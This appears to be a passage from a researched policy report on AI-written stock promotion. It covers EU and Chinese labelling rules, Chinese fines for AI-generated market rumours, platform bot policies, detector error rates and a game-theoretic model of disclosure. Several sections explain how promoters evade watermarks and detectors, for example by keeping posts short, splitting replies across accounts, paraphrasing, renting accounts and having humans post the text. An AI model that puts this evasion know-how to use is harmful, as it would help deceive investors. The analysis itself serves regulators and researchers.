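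A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, and averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. The 200-token threshold is therefore about 150 words, or 800 characters. A 280-character post has around 70 tokens, about a third of the threshold. The operator's accounts could publish a thousand such posts a day, or some 70,000 tokens of promotion, without the Code requiring a watermark on any of them.

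An operator might ask the model for twenty posts in a single reply. That reply would be about 1,400 tokens long, so the provider would have to watermark it. But once the operator splits it between twenty accounts, each post is too short for reliable detection. To find the watermark, an investigator would first have to guess which posts came from the same reply.

The bullish articles in the SEC's 2017 cases would probably have been long enough to need a watermark, as would most newsletters. An investor may still be unable to check for a watermark. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the Code lets providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers.

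The exemption for short text applies only to the hidden mark. A 280-character post about a financial development can still need a visible label, which the operator has to add. So for posts of ordinary length, the AI Act relies on the operator's honesty, because it requires no watermark that would reveal a missing label.

The limit comes from the Code, not the Act. The European Commission's guidelines exempt a narrower group of very short outputs, such as single words and captions. A provider that hasn't signed the Code can use other methods but must show they are adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as adequate. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026.

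### Dates, enforcers and fines

The visible label and the duty on interactive systems have applied since 2 August 2026. Text a model wrote before then needs a label if somebody publishes it on or after that date. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Until then, someone checking a newsletter may have to try each company's detector.

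National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. For companies that signed the Code, the authorities will focus on whether those companies follow it, an approach better suited to AI developers and publishers with known addresses than to stock promoters. National financial regulators enforce the Market Abuse Regulation, so an undisclosed, unlabelled stock post can fall under two authorities.

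The maximum fine under Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. An operator's firm with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000, well below the $75,000 profit in version A. It could be fined up to €1 million for leaving out its name and holdings.

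### One layer for motive, one for machinery

For the 200 accounts, the two layers would require quite different disclosures.

| What readers would learn | Market Abuse Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the accounts | Yes | Only from agents that interact with readers, on the Commission's interpretation |
| That the operator holds 500,000 shares | Yes | No |
| That the company paid for the posts (version B) | Yes, but not clearly the amount | No |
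| That software wrote the posts | No | Usually, unless they count as advertising or a person reviewed them |

The first layer is much more useful to someone deciding whether to buy, because it would connect all 200 accounts to one large shareholder. The visible AI label wouldn't do that. The hidden mark wouldn't either, because the European Commission says that marking concerns how content was made and that providers shouldn't process information about its creator for this purpose.

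The first layer is also easier to enforce once a regulator has found the author. If a post tells people to buy a share and gives no name, the breach is visible in the post itself. To prove that a missing AI label broke the rules, the regulator must show that a machine wrote the text, that the text concerned a matter of public interest, and perhaps that nobody properly reviewed it.

But the naming rule also covers many people who aren't manipulating anything. An amateur who tells a public forum to buy a stock, using a nickname and giving no job title, breaks it just as the operator does. Regulators can't pursue everyone who does this, and trying would waste their time. They have to look first for signs of manipulation, such as dozens of new accounts praising the same thinly traded company, and can then cite the missing names because that violation is the easiest to prove.

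## China's penalties for AI-written stock rumours

Like the EU, China requires labels on AI-generated text. In 2026 its authorities also punished several people for spreading false or misleading information about markets in AI-written posts, but not for failing to label the posts. Chinese investors call such rumours "little essays". Article 56 of the Securities Law prohibits anyone from fabricating or spreading false or misleading information that disrupts the securities market, whether or not they used software to write it.

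### Ban's rewritten article

On 29 August 2025, a blogger surnamed Feng published an article on WeChat, China's main messaging app, falsely claiming that a listed company had received large additional orders for its chips. Another blogger, Ban, found the article online, rewrote it with an AI tool and published the new version the next day, according to *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五* (王, 2026). Feng made 119.83 yuan from this and Ban made 173.70 yuan (about $25). In May 2026 the Beijing bureau of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national markets regulator, confiscated both gains and fined Feng 200,000 yuan and Ban 250,000 yuan (about $36,000).

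These fines are so large because the Securities Law sets a minimum. The regulator confiscates the gain and adds a fine of one to ten times that amount. If there is no gain, or it is below 200,000 yuan, the fine is between 200,000 and 2 million yuan.

Ban asked for a lighter penalty, arguing that an AI tool had generated the text from Feng's article and that Ban had failed to check it carefully but had not meant to mislead the market. The bureau rejected this. According to *“AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌”* (2026), from the business news outlet 第一财经, the bureau reasoned that the rewrite had added exaggerations that made the article more misleading than the original, and that someone running an account with some influence should have realized that publishing it would disrupt the market.

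The defence failed partly because saying "I didn't check what the software wrote" is close to admitting fault if publishers are liable for what they should have realized. The exaggerations the software added probably explain why Ban's fine was higher than Feng's.

A successful plea might not have saved Ban much money. The CSRC's penalty guidelines (中国证监会, 2025) divide each statutory range into lighter, ordinary and heavier tiers. The lightest tier starts at the legal minimum, which was only 50,000 yuan below Ban's fine.

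### A forecast from Nanbu county

On 20 May 2026 a woman surnamed Wang posted an AI-generated article of about 3,000 characters on the news app Toutiao. Police in Nanbu county, Sichuan province, found that it made misleading predictions about the stock market and misrepresented the regulators' policies, and that she had posted it to earn money from page views. 第一财经 reports that they penalised her under China's public-order law rather than the Securities Law, and warned that using AI does not excuse breaking the law.

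Wang's case is more troubling than Ban's. Whether a chip order exists is a matter of fact, but a market forecast can be wrong, or merely unwelcome, without being dishonest. Wang's account of official policy may well have been false. But if the police can punish misleading forecasts, people who are sincerely pessimistic about the market have reason to keep quiet, whether or not they use AI.

### Seventeen articles about soda ash

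An investor surnamed Sun was more like the operator in the invented example, because he traded while he posted. In November 2023 he used an AI tool to turn online rumours about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass, into 17 false articles. He published the first four within about two hours, claiming that a broken boiler had stopped production for at least six months. Two days later he published the other 13 in 42 minutes, this time claiming that an earthquake had damaged the factory. The company told investors the next day that production was normal, as 安 (2026) reports in *四川一男子2年前用AI编造“小作文”被追查*. Sun made about 85,000 yuan trading soda ash futures, contracts to buy or sell the chemical later at a price agreed in advance. In August 2026 the CSRC's Sichuan bureau confiscated this profit and fined him 400,000 yuan under a similar ban in the law on futures.

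Sun argued that his articles had no real effect on the market and that his profit didn't come from them. The bureau replied that he had damaged the normal flow of market information, and that any profit from trading while he was spreading the rumours counted as an illegal gain.

Sun may have been right about the cause of his profit. The 17 articles drew 8,794 views in total by the day after publication, which seems very few for a national futures market. But the bureau didn't have to prove that he had moved the price. It relied on the spread of the articles and the reaction of investors, some of whom had asked the company about the rumours or complained to the regulator's hotline. Such cases are therefore much easier to bring than manipulation cases that depend on a price movement.

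Lawyers quoted in 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) said that false AI-generated content counts as fabrication, and that "the AI compiled it from online rumours" is neither an excuse nor a reason for leniency. Fabrication doesn't require AI. In 2023 another investor took a real news story about iron ore regulation, replaced the key words with "soda ash", and was fined 200,000 yuan, according to 王.

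### One rumour, written with and without AI

In September 2026 the CSRC published decisions against four people over false reports of a change in tax rates. 薄's (2026) report on the decisions, *使用APP“智能生成”文章、发布虚假信息……4人编造和传播虚假信息被处罚*, describes only one of the four, Lu, as having used AI.

| Person | What they did | Penalty from the CSRC |
|---|---|---|
| Lu | Generated an article with an app and posted all of it | Fine of 200,000 yuan |
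| Chen, a finance blogger with over a million followers | Posted the false information | Fine of 200,000 yuan |
| Ma, a securities industry employee | Forwarded a message to other WeChat groups | Fine of 300,000 yuan |
| Zong, a securities industry employee | Made up a message and posted it in a WeChat group | Five-year ban from the securities market |

The CSRC didn't fine Zong because the police had already done so. None of the four made any money.

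Lu paid the minimum fine, the same as a blogger who apparently used no AI, and less than Ma, who wrote nothing. The CSRC seems to have treated working in the securities industry as more serious than using a language model. That is sensible because an employee of a securities firm should know not to forward an unverified rumour about taxes, and people are more likely to believe her.

### Did the posts move prices?

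There is little evidence that the AI-written articles affected any share price. Feng and Ban published while the Chinese exchanges were closed for the weekend, so nobody could trade there on the articles until Monday, when any reaction would have been mixed with the market's response to other news. The press reports don't name the company, which makes any reaction harder to check.

The clearest price movements followed posts that apparently involved no AI. On 2 July 2026 a man surnamed An posted a vulgar bet that shares in Offcn Education would rise twentyfold within a year. The joke spread across several platforms over the weekend, and on Monday 6 July the stock opened at its daily upper limit. That day, another person, Qiao, posted a similar joke about Gongjin Electronics. Its shares also hit their limit and stayed there until the close, although related stocks did not follow. An made no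 profit, while Qiao gained 8,451 yuan. The CSRC confiscated Qiao's gain and fined each of them 200,000 yuan, according to 证券时报's *证监会，严打！“南京路宝宝总”被罚，作案细节曝光* (2026).

A company's own misleading post can have a similar effect. In February 2026, Shuangliang Eco-Energy announced on WeChat that it supplied SpaceX, and its shares rose by the daily limit of 10%. That evening it admitted that the orders made up only 0.11% of its revenue. The shares fell 10% the next trading day, and the company was fined 13 million yuan, as Shi (2026) reports in *Strict curbs on misleading info to guard investors*.

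An and Lu received the same fine, although a company's shares jumped after An's joke and Lu's article had no reported effect on any price. Under the Securities Law, the size of the fine depends on what the author gained, not on what other investors lost.

### How likely does punishment have to be?

Suppose an operator expects to gain G from a rumour. If nobody catches the operator, the profit is G. If the regulator does, it confiscates G and imposes a fine F, so the operator ends up F worse off than if they had done nothing. With a probability p of being caught, the expected profit is:

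(1 − p) × G − p × F

The average profit is positive as long as p, the chance of being caught, is below G/(G + F). An operator who cares only about average profit will stop only if p is higher than that. The table applies the formula to the cases above and to an invented scheme that makes 10 million yuan.

| Case | Gain (yuan) | Fine (yuan) | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
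| Feng | 119.83 | 200,000 | 0.06% |
| Ban | 173.70 | 250,000 | 0.07% |
| Qiao | 8,451 | 200,000 | 4.1% |
| Sun | 85,000 | 400,000 | 17.5% |
| Large scheme, fined one times the gain | 10 million | 10 million | 50% |
| Large scheme, fined ten times the gain | 10 million | 100 million | 9.1% |

A one-in-1,440 chance of being caught would have made the article not worth the risk for Ban. A large scheme that drew the minimum fine would be worthwhile unless the operator expected to be caught at least half the time. The 200,000-yuan minimum is severe for somebody who makes 173.70 yuan, but it doesn't increase the penalty once the gain reaches 200,000 yuan.

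In 2025 the CSRC handled 19 cases involving false information, according to *CSRC* (2026), a summary of its enforcement work. If each case caught one author like Ban, 19 cases a year would make such articles unprofitable on average, as long as there were fewer than about 27,000 articles. If every case involved a large scheme and ended in the minimum fine, 19 cases would make such schemes unprofitable on average only if there were fewer than 38 of them.

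The formula probably overstates how well the law deters small authors, because it uses what they made rather than what they expected to make. Ban surely hoped for more than 173.70 yuan. If Ban had expected 10,000 yuan, the chance of being caught would have had to be 3.8% to deter Ban, more than fifty times the chance needed for 173.70 yuan. Some operators also can't pay a large fine, and others live abroad, where the CSRC can't easily collect it.

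The formula may understate how strongly the penalties deter large schemes. The regulator can set a fine well above the minimum, and big trades attract attention. It can also use the law against market manipulation. In 2025 it imposed penalties of more than 83 million yuan on an online personality surnamed Jin for scalping 32 stocks, and banned Jin from the market.

Authors may be easier to find in China than in many other countries, because Chinese law requires platforms to verify users' real identities. 每日经济新闻's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万* (2026), a newspaper commentary, argues that generating text, posting it and trading on it all leave digital traces. It credits big-data surveillance with catching Sun despite his modest profit. That may be true, but investors had also reported his articles to the hotline, and the company had sent him a lawyer's letter. He was fined 32 months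 after he wrote the articles.

### What the labelling measures require

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, two days after Ban's article appeared. They cover text, images, audio and video, and require two kinds of label.

The visible label is a notice that readers can easily see. For text, the company providing the AI service can put words or a symbol at the beginning, middle or end, or display a notice beside it. The hidden label goes into a file's metadata, the information stored alongside its contents. It marks the content as AI-generated, identifies the company that provided the service and includes a reference number for the content.

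A user who publishes AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Users can ask an AI provider for text without a visible label, but the provider must first make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling it. The provider must also keep a record of the request for at least six months. That record could help investigators find the person behind an anonymous post, if they can work out which provider to ask.

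Platforms must check file metadata for a hidden AI label. If they find one, they must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user has declared the use of AI, the notice says that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

Ordinary text posts can't carry metadata, so a platform checking a stock forum either relies on the operator's declaration or guesses who wrote the text.

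The measures leave penalties to other laws. A label also does not excuse false content, so Lu could still have been fined if he had marked the article about taxes "AI-generated". The label might have made some readers more cautious, but it could also have been evidence that he posted the text without checking it, knowing a machine had written it.

### Labels on financial posts

TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports that a campaign to enforce the labelling rules led to penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, about 40 per account. The violations included invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fabricated incidents, which suggests that the authorities concentrated on content that was deceptive as well as unlabelled. TechNode doesn't mention financial posts among the violations.

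The nearest financial example is from December 2025, when the internet regulator and the CSRC jointly closed or penalised a batch of accounts for spreading false information and illegally promoting stocks, according to Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025). Missing labels may have played some part, but they were not among the stated reasons. There seems to be no published case of anyone being punished for an accurate stock post merely because it lacked an AI label.

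In June 2026, nine months after the measures took effect, finance professor Tian Lihui was still recommending that platforms use AI labelling systems against stock rumours, 第一财经 reports. He also wanted to let companies request a temporary trading halt while they refuted a serious rumour. A halt would probably protect investors better than a label, since it would stop them from buying before the company had responded.

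Platforms that enforce the labelling rules can wrongly accuse users. 北京互联网法院's *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026), a case summary from the Beijing Internet Court, describes a platform that hid a user's text as unlabelled AI content and barred him from posting for a day. He sued, saying he had written it himself. The platform replied that software and a human reviewer had both identified the text as AI-generated, but refused to explain how, citing trade secrets. The court ruled for the user. It accepted that the platform could check posts for AI, but held that it needed a reasonable basis for its findings and had to give some explanation. It also thought it unrealistic to expect drafts of something a person had written on the spot. The platform had to restore the text and delete the violation from his record.

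Most people who comment on stock forums also write on the spot and keep no drafts. A one-day ban could silence an honest critic throughout a pump and dump, and winning in court months later would not help the people who had bought the shares.

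## Platform rules, detection and evasion

Most stock posts never reach a regulator or a court, so the platform's rules are usually the ones that matter day to day. A platform can suspend an account without proving fraud or identifying its operator, but it can't fine the operator or confiscate a trading profit. It also has to find the automated accounts among millions of real ones.

### What X requires

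X, formerly Twitter, has required bots to identify themselves since March 2020. Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* (2020) describes the original rule, which applied to developers who used Twitter's tools to post automatically. They had to disclose both that an account was a bot and who ran it.

A similar rule applies today to accounts that post through X's API, the official channel for outside software. X's *Developer Agreement* requires such an account to display an "Automated" label and to state in its profile that it is a bot and who operates it. X's *About automated account labels* adds that the bot must stay linked to an account run by a human. Readers can therefore trace a labelled bot to its operator, but perhaps only by username, since X gives "Bot by @yourcompany" as an example of a sufficient statement.

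X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, also limit what a labelled bot may do. It may publish useful information, such as a news feed, but may not try to influence trending topics or reply to people merely because their posts contain a keyword. A bot that answers everyone who mentions a ticker symbol therefore breaks the rules. An operator may not publish substantially similar posts from several accounts or automate several accounts for substantially the same purpose, and needs X's written approval before running an AI reply bot. X can hide an offender's posts from search results or suspend the account.

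Accounts that pose as invented people break a different rule. X told US Senator Mark Warner in a letter that users may not pose as a nonexistent person to mislead others, including by using a computer-generated picture of a person. The account posing as a nurse from Ohio would break this rule even if a human wrote all its posts.

The operator of the 200 accounts in the invented example therefore breaks several of X's rules, but none of those rules requires the operator to disclose the 500,000 shares.

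In version B, where the company pays for the posts, X's Paid Partnerships Policy may apply too. People who are paid to promote products or services must include clear wording such as "Ad" or "Promoted Content", according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026). In March 2026 X introduced a "Paid partnership" label for this purpose, along with a "Made with AI" label that authors can add to their posts. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said undisclosed promotions make people distrust what they read on X, Dataconomy reports. But the paid label doesn't include the amount, so a stock promoter who disclosed nothing else would repeat Kim Kardashian's mistake of writing "#AD" without saying how much she was paid.

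### The other large platforms

Elsewhere, AI rules mostly concern pictures, video and sound. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Of these platforms, 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content, and 18 of those 27 had rules on disclosing or labelling it. Only two, OnlyFans and Pixabay, required users to disclose all AI-generated content.

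YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram required disclosure mainly for realistic media that could mislead people. On YouTube, a creator had to disclose an AI-generated fund manager who looked real, but not the use of AI for "production assistance". A real person reading out an AI-written stock tip would therefore probably not have to disclose that AI wrote it. Reddit required labels on political advertisements that contained AI-generated content. It had no general disclosure rule, but individual communities can set their own.

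The table combines these findings with the platforms' rules on paid promotion.

| Platform | AI or automation | Payment | Holdings | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Label and named operator for bots | Yes, but not the amount | No | Reduced visibility, suspension |
| Reddit | AI-generated content in political ads | Tag for brand-related posts | No | Removal, suspension |
| YouTube | Realistic AI-generated media | Yes, but not the amount | No | Automatic label, penalties for repeated breaches |
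| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated media | Yes, but not the amount | No | Automatic label |
| Facebook and Instagram | Realistic AI-generated media | Yes, but not the amount | No | Automatic label, penalties for repeated breaches |

Enforcement of the AI rules was mild. Gao and colleagues found that 13 platforms labeled AI-generated content themselves when they detected it, but only five described penalties for users who repeatedly failed to disclose it. The automatic labels depend largely on metadata and watermarks in media files, which ordinary text posts don't have. So on most platforms, authors had no duty to label AI-written stock posts, and the platform had no reliable way to label them itself.

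A few sites set stricter rules for text. Medium required disclosure of AI-generated writing and kept fully AI-generated articles out of its recommendations. Yelp and the programming site Stack Overflow banned AI-generated contributions. Both depend on readers believing that a contributor has eaten the meal or tested the code, and a stock forum has a similar interest in whether its members own the stocks they discuss.

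### Investor sites

Seeking Alpha publishes investment articles by outside authors and, unlike the large platforms, asks them to disclose their positions. In its standard statement, authors say whether they hold a position in the companies discussed and whether anyone other than Seeking Alpha is paying for the article. Those without a position also say whether they plan to open one within the next 72 hours.

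Platforms rarely ask about future trades, which are what readers of a stock tip most need to know about. But the question covers only plans to open a position. The operator in version A would disclose owning the shares but could omit the plan to sell half of them.

Seeking Alpha also has to rely on what its authors tell it. Some of the paid articles in the SEC's 2017 cases appeared there with false statements that nobody had paid for them. Those statements later made the cases easier to prove, but by then people had already read the articles.

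Stocktwits is a site for short messages about stocks, similar to X. Users can tag a message "bullish" or "bearish", but the tag doesn't show whether they own the stock. Two hundred bullish messages from 200 accounts look like a poll of investors, even if one person controls all the accounts.

### What the takedown figures show

In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies. Bier objected to "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop" (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours (Montti, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, 2026). Spammers could presumably read these updates too.

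The figure of 42,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how many such accounts X missed. The campaign would have removed 84% of them if there were 50,000 in total, but less than 1% if there were five million. One user who praised the campaign thought that millions were left, though that was only an impression.

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. X's statement warned that these posts "could manipulate a legitimate debate" (Fox Business, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, the accounts shared cartoons about data centres and electricity bills that were probably made with ChatGPT. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta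 called the announcement X's first public takedown in years (*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*).

Hardly anyone had seen the posts, whereas X's announcement had 3.2 million views. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

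Linvill called the affair a "non-story", and it was weak evidence of foreign influence. It is more encouraging as evidence of X's detection, because suspending an account after two posts is much more useful than after two hundred. But X named no accounts, so outsiders could check the numbers it announced only because Linvill's university had kept copies.

Neither announcement concerned stock promotion. Platforms would help investors more if they reported how many of the removed accounts had promoted securities and how long those accounts had been active.

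### Detecting automation from text and behaviour

A text detector looks for statistical patterns that are more common in a model's writing than in a person's. Like watermarks, these patterns are hard to detect in short posts. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) cites a 2019 finding that even experts struggled to recognise text from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) states that detectors often achieve less than 80% accuracy and perform unevenly across languages.

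An account's behaviour can reveal more than its text. Early detection methods measured an account's age, how often it posted and its ratio of accounts followed to followers. Later ones also examined when accounts posted and how they were connected. A language model can give each of 200 accounts its own writing style, but the accounts can still be linked if they all opened in the same month and mention the same obscure company.

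Bots can imitate people's habits, and Ferrara warns that real people can also behave like bots. A retired investor, for example, might post sixty times a day about one stock. Detecting a group is safer than detecting a single account, because 200 strangers are much less likely to behave alike by coincidence than one person is to have a strange habit.

### Why a good detector makes so many mistakes

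Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 2% are covertly automated. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly automated posts | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Other posts | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 27,800 flags, 9,800, or about 35%, are wrong. The detector rarely flags an innocent post, but innocent posts outnumber automated ones 49 to 1.

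If only 0.2% of the posts were automated, about 85% of the flags would be wrong. A weaker detector would also do much worse. If 2% of a million posts were automated, a detector that judged 80% of both kinds of post correctly would flag 196,000 human-written posts and only 16,000 automated ones, so 92% of its flags would be wrong.

Catching more automated posts would barely reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Even if the original detector caught all 20,000, a third of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that share to 5%.

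A platform can reduce false accusations by judging accounts instead of posts. For example, it could act only when the detector flags at least three of an account's ten latest posts. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts and its errors are independent, this rule would catch about one human account in 8,800. In practice the errors aren't independent, because someone whose natural style resembles a model's will be flagged repeatedly. That person may be writing in a second language or may like tidy paragraphs.

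The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 35% error rate may be tolerable if a flag only sends the account to a human reviewer. It is much too high for publicly labelling somebody a bot, especially as Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal against a mistaken AI label.

Since October 2026, X has asked accounts it suspects of being bots to complete a "liveness" test to show that a real person runs them (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*; MediaPost, 2026, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'*). Users flagged by mistake can quickly correct the error, but the test doesn't show who wrote the posts or who profits from them.

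### Matching posts to trading

A more direct way to look for manipulation is to compare what people post with what happens in the market. Neela (2025), in *AIMM*, describes a system that does this with Reddit posts and daily share prices. It gives each stock a risk score between 0 and 1 for each day, based on five signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of posts about the stock | 25% |
| How positive the posts are | 15% |
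| Share of posts from bot-like accounts | 20% |
| Share of post pairs with nearly identical wording | 20% |
| Unusual trading volume or price change | 20% |

The bot signal is crude. An account scores 0.7 for posting more than ten times a day and 0.3 for posting in fewer than three Reddit communities, and it counts as bot-like if its total is above 0.5. Only frequent posting can therefore put an account above the threshold. The operator's 200 accounts could each publish five posts a day, a thousand in total, without any of them counting as bot-like.

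The wording signal works best against copied messages. If a scripted bot chose each post at random from thirty very different sentences, any two of its posts would have about a 3% chance of matching. A language model that wrote each post from scratch might produce no matches.

Neela tested AIMM on 33 days of trading in individual stocks. Thirty were normal, and three came from the 2021 surges in GameStop, AMC and BlackBerry, when many small investors on Reddit bought the shares. AIMM missed all three events at its default threshold of 0.5 but detected them all at 0.2, with no false alarms.

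The second result is very weak evidence because, with only three events, it is easy to find a threshold that happens to work. Neela also couldn't obtain the original Reddit posts from 2021, so the test used invented figures designed to match published descriptions of the surges. The share prices were real, but AIMM was tested on Reddit patterns that its developer had put there.

Some of the results also contradict each other. Neela reports that AIMM gave warnings about GameStop 22 days before the peak, with scores above 0.55, but also reports that its highest score that January was 0.45. Neela describes the work as a proof of concept and recommends testing it on at least 100 events. The idea deserves that test, preferably on real pump-and-dump schemes in small companies, where the operator's accounts would make up a larger share of the conversation.

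Even a much better version would use only public prices and trading volumes, which don't show who traded. Regulators can get traders' identities from brokers. The cases against Andrew Left and against Sun, who wrote the soda ash articles, both compared the author's posts with his trades. This method works equally well for human and automated authors, and it reveals the motive, which an AI label leaves out. But investigators must first connect an anonymous account to a trader. It may be easier to start with whoever sold a lot of stock during a sudden burst of praise and work back to the account.

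### How operators avoid disclosure and detection

An operator can avoid a bot label most easily by not declaring the bot. When Twitter launched the label, account owners had to opt in and the company didn't audit those who did, so owners of bad bots could simply not declare them, according to Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it*. X now requires the label, but the operator still has to switch it on. The rule therefore works well for a weather bot, whose owner has nothing to hide and could lose the account by breaking the rule.

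Other operators have a person publish what the software writes. This makes X's rules on automated accounts as hard to apply as California's law. A liveness test doesn't help either, because the person can take it.

Rewording defeats detectors that look for copied text, and can also weaken the patterns that reveal a model's writing. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that paraphrased text can evade AI detectors. Writing the same message in 200 ways used to take effort, but a language model can do it with almost none. Detectors that rely on timing, account history and trading are less affected, so platforms would be unwise to depend on text alone.

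Some operators may rent accounts from real people. Such an account has a history, genuine followers and an owner who can pass a verification test, so it lacks most of the usual warning signs. X holds users responsible for what outside applications do with their accounts. This gives owners a reason to refuse, but if X removes a rented account, the operator loses only the rent.

Operators abroad can be difficult to punish even after somebody finds their accounts. In 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. The operators had used AI to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American, who promoted the Russian government's aims. Seizures like these can end a campaign, but they don't bring in the people who ran it. A foreign stock promoter is somewhat more exposed than a propagandist,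 because he needs a broker to profit from a US stock, and the broker keeps records and can freeze the money. This safeguard is weaker for crypto tokens.

Finally, operators can move the conversation into private groups. In December 2025 the SEC sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four supposed investment clubs over a scheme that allegedly took at least $14 million from small investors. Social media advertisements led people to WhatsApp groups, where the organisers posed as financial professionals and offered tips that they said came from AI. The tips led members to the trading platforms, which the SEC alleges were fake. The agency had another case over WhatsApp groups in September 2026.

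WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so its owner, Meta, can't routinely scan them for automated text or undisclosed payments. Outsiders also can't see the posts to contradict them. The platform that carried the advertisement has the best chance to intervene because it can act before anyone joins the group. In the December case, an AI label would have been useless because the organisers used AI as a selling point.

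### When does it pay to disclose?

Wu and colleagues built a mathematical model of creators who choose between making content themselves, using AI and disclosing it, and using AI while concealing it. Creators in the model earn money from engagement, and the platform takes a share. Both kinds of AI user have the same production costs, so the choice between disclosing and concealing depends on what each earns. Before the platform's share, these earnings are:

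Disclose: f × v

Conceal: (1 − β) × v + β × (f × k × v − p)

AI content has a value of v, relative to 1 for human-made content. Readers who see an AI label value the content at a fraction f of v. The platform detects concealed AI content with probability β. If it does, readers apply a further discount k because the creator misled them, and the platform imposes a penalty p.

In their illustrations, Wu and colleagues set β at 0.6 and k at 0.8. If AI content is as good as human content (v = 1) and there is no penalty, concealment is the better choice for any AI user whose labelled content would keep less than 77% of its value. A penalty of 0.2 lowers this threshold to 54%. Disclosure becomes the better choice for all AI users only when the penalty reaches about 0.67, or two thirds of the content's value.

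The model predicts that creators will disclose their use of AI if their readers don't mind it and conceal it otherwise. A label would do little harm to an automatic digest of company news, but it would remove nearly all the appeal of an automated account posing as a nurse from Ohio. Most labels would therefore appear on posts like the digest, whose readers have the least need for them.

The platform in the model sets the penalty for concealment to maximise its own revenue, not to protect readers. When AI content is poor, the penalty is high enough to deter concealment. When the content is better, the platform tolerates some concealment, and when it is very good, the platform sets no penalty, because labels and penalties would reduce engagement with popular posts. The platform prefers a disclosure rule to relying on its detector only when the quality of AI content and the cost savings are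 both moderate. Language models now write short posts well and almost for free, so a platform that cared only about engagement might have little reason to enforce such a rule.

The model also assumes that a human creator wrongly flagged by the detector can always clear their name at no cost. Few platforms offer appeals against AI labels, so the model probably understates the harm enforcement does to honest people.

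Stock promoters differ from these creators because they earn their money in the market. In version A, the operator makes $75,000 if readers believe in the 200 investors. Suppose honest labels would reduce this to $15,000. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that the platform removes the accounts before the operator can sell at a profit, and that replacing them costs $2,000. The expected profit from concealment is then:

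0.4 × $75,000 − 0.6 × $2,000 = $28,800

This is nearly twice the profit from disclosure. For disclosure to be more profitable, the platform would need about a 78% chance of stopping the campaign in time, or, with the same 60% chance of detection, being caught would have to cost the operator more than $25,000.

A platform can't easily impose a penalty like that. It can withhold advertising revenue, but the operator doesn't need it. It can remove the accounts after the sale, but by then they have served their purpose. A regulator can take the trading profit and add a fine, so the most useful thing a platform can do after detecting the accounts too late is to preserve their records and pass them to the regulator.

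## What automated promotion has done to prices

In the invented example, 200 automated accounts push a share from $1 to $1.30. Researchers have found many real bots promoting stocks and tokens, but have found it much harder to show that the bots moved prices. Bots may raise a price, or they may gather around assets that are already rising. An event such as a new exchange listing can also attract both bots and buyers.

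### Obscure stocks next to famous ones

On Twitter, a dollar sign before a ticker symbol marks a post about a stock, so a search for $AAPL brings up posts about Apple. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, described how bots exploited this. They collected about nine million tweets about US stocks from May to September 2017 and counted the tweets about each of 6,689 stocks hour by hour. They found 1,926 bursts, which they defined as hours when the count was more than ten standard deviations above the stock's average.

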